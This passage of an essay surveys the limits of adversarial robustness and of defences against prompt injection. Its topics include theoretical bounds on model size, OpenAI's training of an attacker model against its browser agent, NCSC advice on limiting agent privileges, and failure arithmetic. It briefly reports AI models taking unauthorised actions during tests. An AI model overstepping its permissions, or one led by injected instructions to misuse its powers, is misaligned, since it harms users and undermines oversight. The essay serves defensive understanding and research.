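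But the number of extra examples needed depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is either +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes any small change, so one example is again enough. Handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, which helps explain why researchers made networks robust on them much earlier than on photographs.

Real photographs don't follow the first model exactly, but its general prediction has held up, since the best robust networks on CIFAR-10 were trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Not all of the additional data need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) divided a network's errors under attack into answers that change when someone alters the image and answers that were wrong in the first place. Training can reduce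 the first kind of error without labels, and unlabelled photographs are plentiful.

More data may still not be enough. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more training data can widen the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models.

### How large a model has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many adjustable weights a model needs if it is to fit its training data and also be smooth. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the input. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they proved that

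L ≥ √(n × d / p)

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of dimensions and p is the number of weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. With one weight per image, L would be at least about 55. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take about 154 million weights.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its weights, and the weights aren't enormous.
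- The data satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs.
- The labels are partly unpredictable, and the model fits its training data more closely than that unpredictability should allow, so it has memorised some of the noise.

Most neural networks meet the first assumption. The second is uncertain for real images, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of √(n / p) for any kind of data, which leaves open the possibility that about n weights are enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended results of this type to the error measures that classifiers commonly use. Bubeck and Sellke point out that developers can avoid the third assumption by stopping training before the model starts to memorise noise.

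Bubeck and Sellke also roughly estimated that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 billion to 100 billion weights, though they call this highly speculative. Robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and one billion, so researchers might have failed only because their networks were too small. The estimate depends on how many dimensions the photographs really have. Bubeck and Sellke assumed a few thousand, but they also cite an estimate of about 40, which would reduce the requirement to about 560 million weights. They give a technical reason why the lower number may be misleading, but the range is too wide for the theorem to show that the networks failed because they were too small.

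A model can meet the theorem's minimum and still be fragile. The theorem is also hard to apply to language models, because a token cannot change by a tiny amount as a colour value can, and a planted instruction or a forged invoice is not a tiny change.

### An opponent who keeps trying

Another argument for pessimism, independent of the mathematics of smooth functions, is that a developer has to release a defence before attackers respond to it. The attackers can then study the defence, try as many variants of an attack as they like and use whichever one works. They have done this to the image defence modelled on eye movements, the Go programs and most published defences against prompt injection.

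But persistent attackers succeed only if the defence has a hole. For years, attackers broke into websites by typing database commands into ordinary forms, a method called SQL injection. In a post comparing this with prompt injection, David C, technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. Developers had adopted a way of passing text to a database so that it can never act as a command, however many times an attacker tries. He doubts that language models will get an equivalent defence.

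The defence can also change over time. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a language model to attack the company's own browser agent. The attacking model tries an idea in a simulation, sees how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the idea before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so the company hopes to find new attacks before they do. The approach is sensible, but the company does not report how often attacks succeeded before and after the training, so it is hard to judge whether the agent is becoming harder to attack.

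Attackers can also give themselves away while practising. David C recommends logging what a model does, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may show up as strange requests to tools. This works less well against someone who practises on their own copy of the agent.

People face persistent deceivers too, and most organisations manage even though their employees can be fooled. Some safeguards work without anyone recognising a lie when they hear it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so other software limits the refunds each customer can receive. Similarly, banks can require a second person to approve a large transfer, and courts can make a fraudster pay the money back.

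The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing agents that fall for prompt injection with people who fall for scams. It argues that people can learn to avoid scams, whereas only OpenAI can repair its agent, and that the comparison makes the agent's failures seem acceptable. It is fair to hold OpenAI responsible, because users can't inspect or retrain the model, but the claim that people can learn is weaker, since phishing training at the San Diego hospital system had little effect. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a successful attack on a shared model can be repeated on all its users, so limits designed for individual human mistakes may be too loose.

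### What human sight proves

People recognise photographs despite small changes that defeat ordinary networks, so vision can be both accurate and robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* calls human vision a proof that such classifiers exist. Ten years of work have not produced an artificial one. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues wrote that neural networks were still far less robust than human vision, or at least that the changes that fool networks do not fool people.

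Their qualification matters because nobody can calculate the worst possible change for a human eye. People also fall for illusions. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails, even to someone who knows the trick.

People may also face the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some image datasets, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision might give up a little accuracy for a lot of robustness. That would be excellent for most uses, but it isn't the same as having both.

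Human vision also shows only that some system can resist small changes to images, not that any system can reliably detect lies. Even the people who had helpful background information in the experiments by Blair and his colleagues made many mistakes, so AI developers have no human example of near-perfect lie detection to copy.

### Those who expect training and scale to be enough

Bubeck and Sellke come close to this position for images when they suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because networks are too small. Yang and colleagues also think the problem is solvable, but expect progress from improving the whole training process, including network design and the methods that help networks generalise.

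In a March 2026 post, OpenAI said it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a human worker, though using such a model won't always be feasible or affordable. Three months earlier, the company had written that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The two statements are compatible, because a system can resist manipulation better than people do and still sometimes fail.

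### Those who want a different design

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2022 position paper that making existing models larger would not be enough. He proposed a system built around a world model, which would predict the consequences of possible actions in an abstract form instead of every word or pixel. The psychologist Gary Marcus called in 2020 for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, stored knowledge and reasoning, whereas LeCun hopes to do without explicit symbols. Both were writing about intelligence in general, so neither proposal is a worked-out defence against fraud.

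*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) favours causal models, which would avoid shortcuts by using the factors that cause the outcome. Those factors should still help predict the outcome when conditions change.

That is promising for accidental shortcuts, but harder to apply to fraud. A shop's layout and web address are effects of what its owner did, so a detector has to work backward from them to judge whether the shop is fake. The address is a better cue than the layout because a fraudster can't easily obtain the real company's address. A useful causal model would therefore have to include what a deceiver can and can't change. The same paper cites a proof that any agent robust across many environments must have learned a causal model implicitly. If so, a network might acquire one through ordinary training, without a new design.

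### Those who advise managing a lasting weakness

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks on their behalf. He thinks developers can reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and that they should not use a language model for a task if they can't accept the remaining risk.

His main recommendation is to limit what the system can do. He quotes a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email could not then send the user's files, since the stranger could not do so either. The rule is easy to understand, but it would hinder the many useful tasks that involve reading a stranger's message and then acting on it.

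The centre repeated its general advice in 2026, after AI models took unauthorised actions during tests. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, and warned against relying on detection after an incident. He was not discussing prompt injection specifically.

OpenAI has adopted much of the same approach. It reasons that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that can do harm, so blocking the harmful action is enough even if the agent has been fooled. One safeguard in ChatGPT checks whether the agent is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, and either asks the user or blocks the transfer. OpenAI also acknowledges that filters for malicious text face the same difficulty as lie detectors, often without the context they need. Some companies that sell agent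 software seem to agree. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the vendor's chief executive, Mick McNeil, as saying that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection.

Nenad Tomašev, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more pessimistic about using agents widely. In an interview reported by Search Engine Journal, he argued that any system with many interactions will eventually fail unless each interaction is completely reliable. If an agent goes wrong on one web page in 10,000 and visits 1,000 pages a month, its user has about a 10% chance of at least one failure a month. Out of a million such users, roughly 95,000 would be affected each month.

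The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't follow that such systems can't work. People keep using payment cards despite some fraud because the losses are limited and banks often refund them. Whether an agent is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does as well as how often it happens. Users might put up with an agent that wasted ninety-five thousand clicks, but the product would not survive if it emptied that many bank accounts.

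### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly training makes new attacks harder to find. If each round greatly increases the computing needed to find the next successful attack, few criminals will eventually be able to afford one, even if the model is never perfect. OpenAI considers its early results promising, but in Go, finding new attacks still took little computing after nine rounds. Companies could help settle this by publishing how much computing it takes to find a working attack on each new version of a model.

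Another open question is whether a model can reliably track who wrote each sentence. David C thinks current models cannot, and that marking some text as data makes confusion less likely but doesn't prevent it. ASIDE's results suggest that changing the architecture helps, but its tests covered only single exchanges. If such a design withstood adaptive attacks on long tasks, it would undermine the case that prompt injection is permanent.

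People who favour outside limits also assume they can be strict enough to prevent serious harm while leaving the agent useful. CaMeL's results are encouraging, but nobody has shown that users would keep reading its confirmation requests after months of approving harmless ones.

Whether a system can catch an ordinary lie depends mainly on whether it has access to something that distinguishes the lie from the truth. If the courier has no record of the parcel, using a larger model or a new architecture won't reveal what happened to it. If a record exists, the system may need only permission to read it and a rule requiring it to check.
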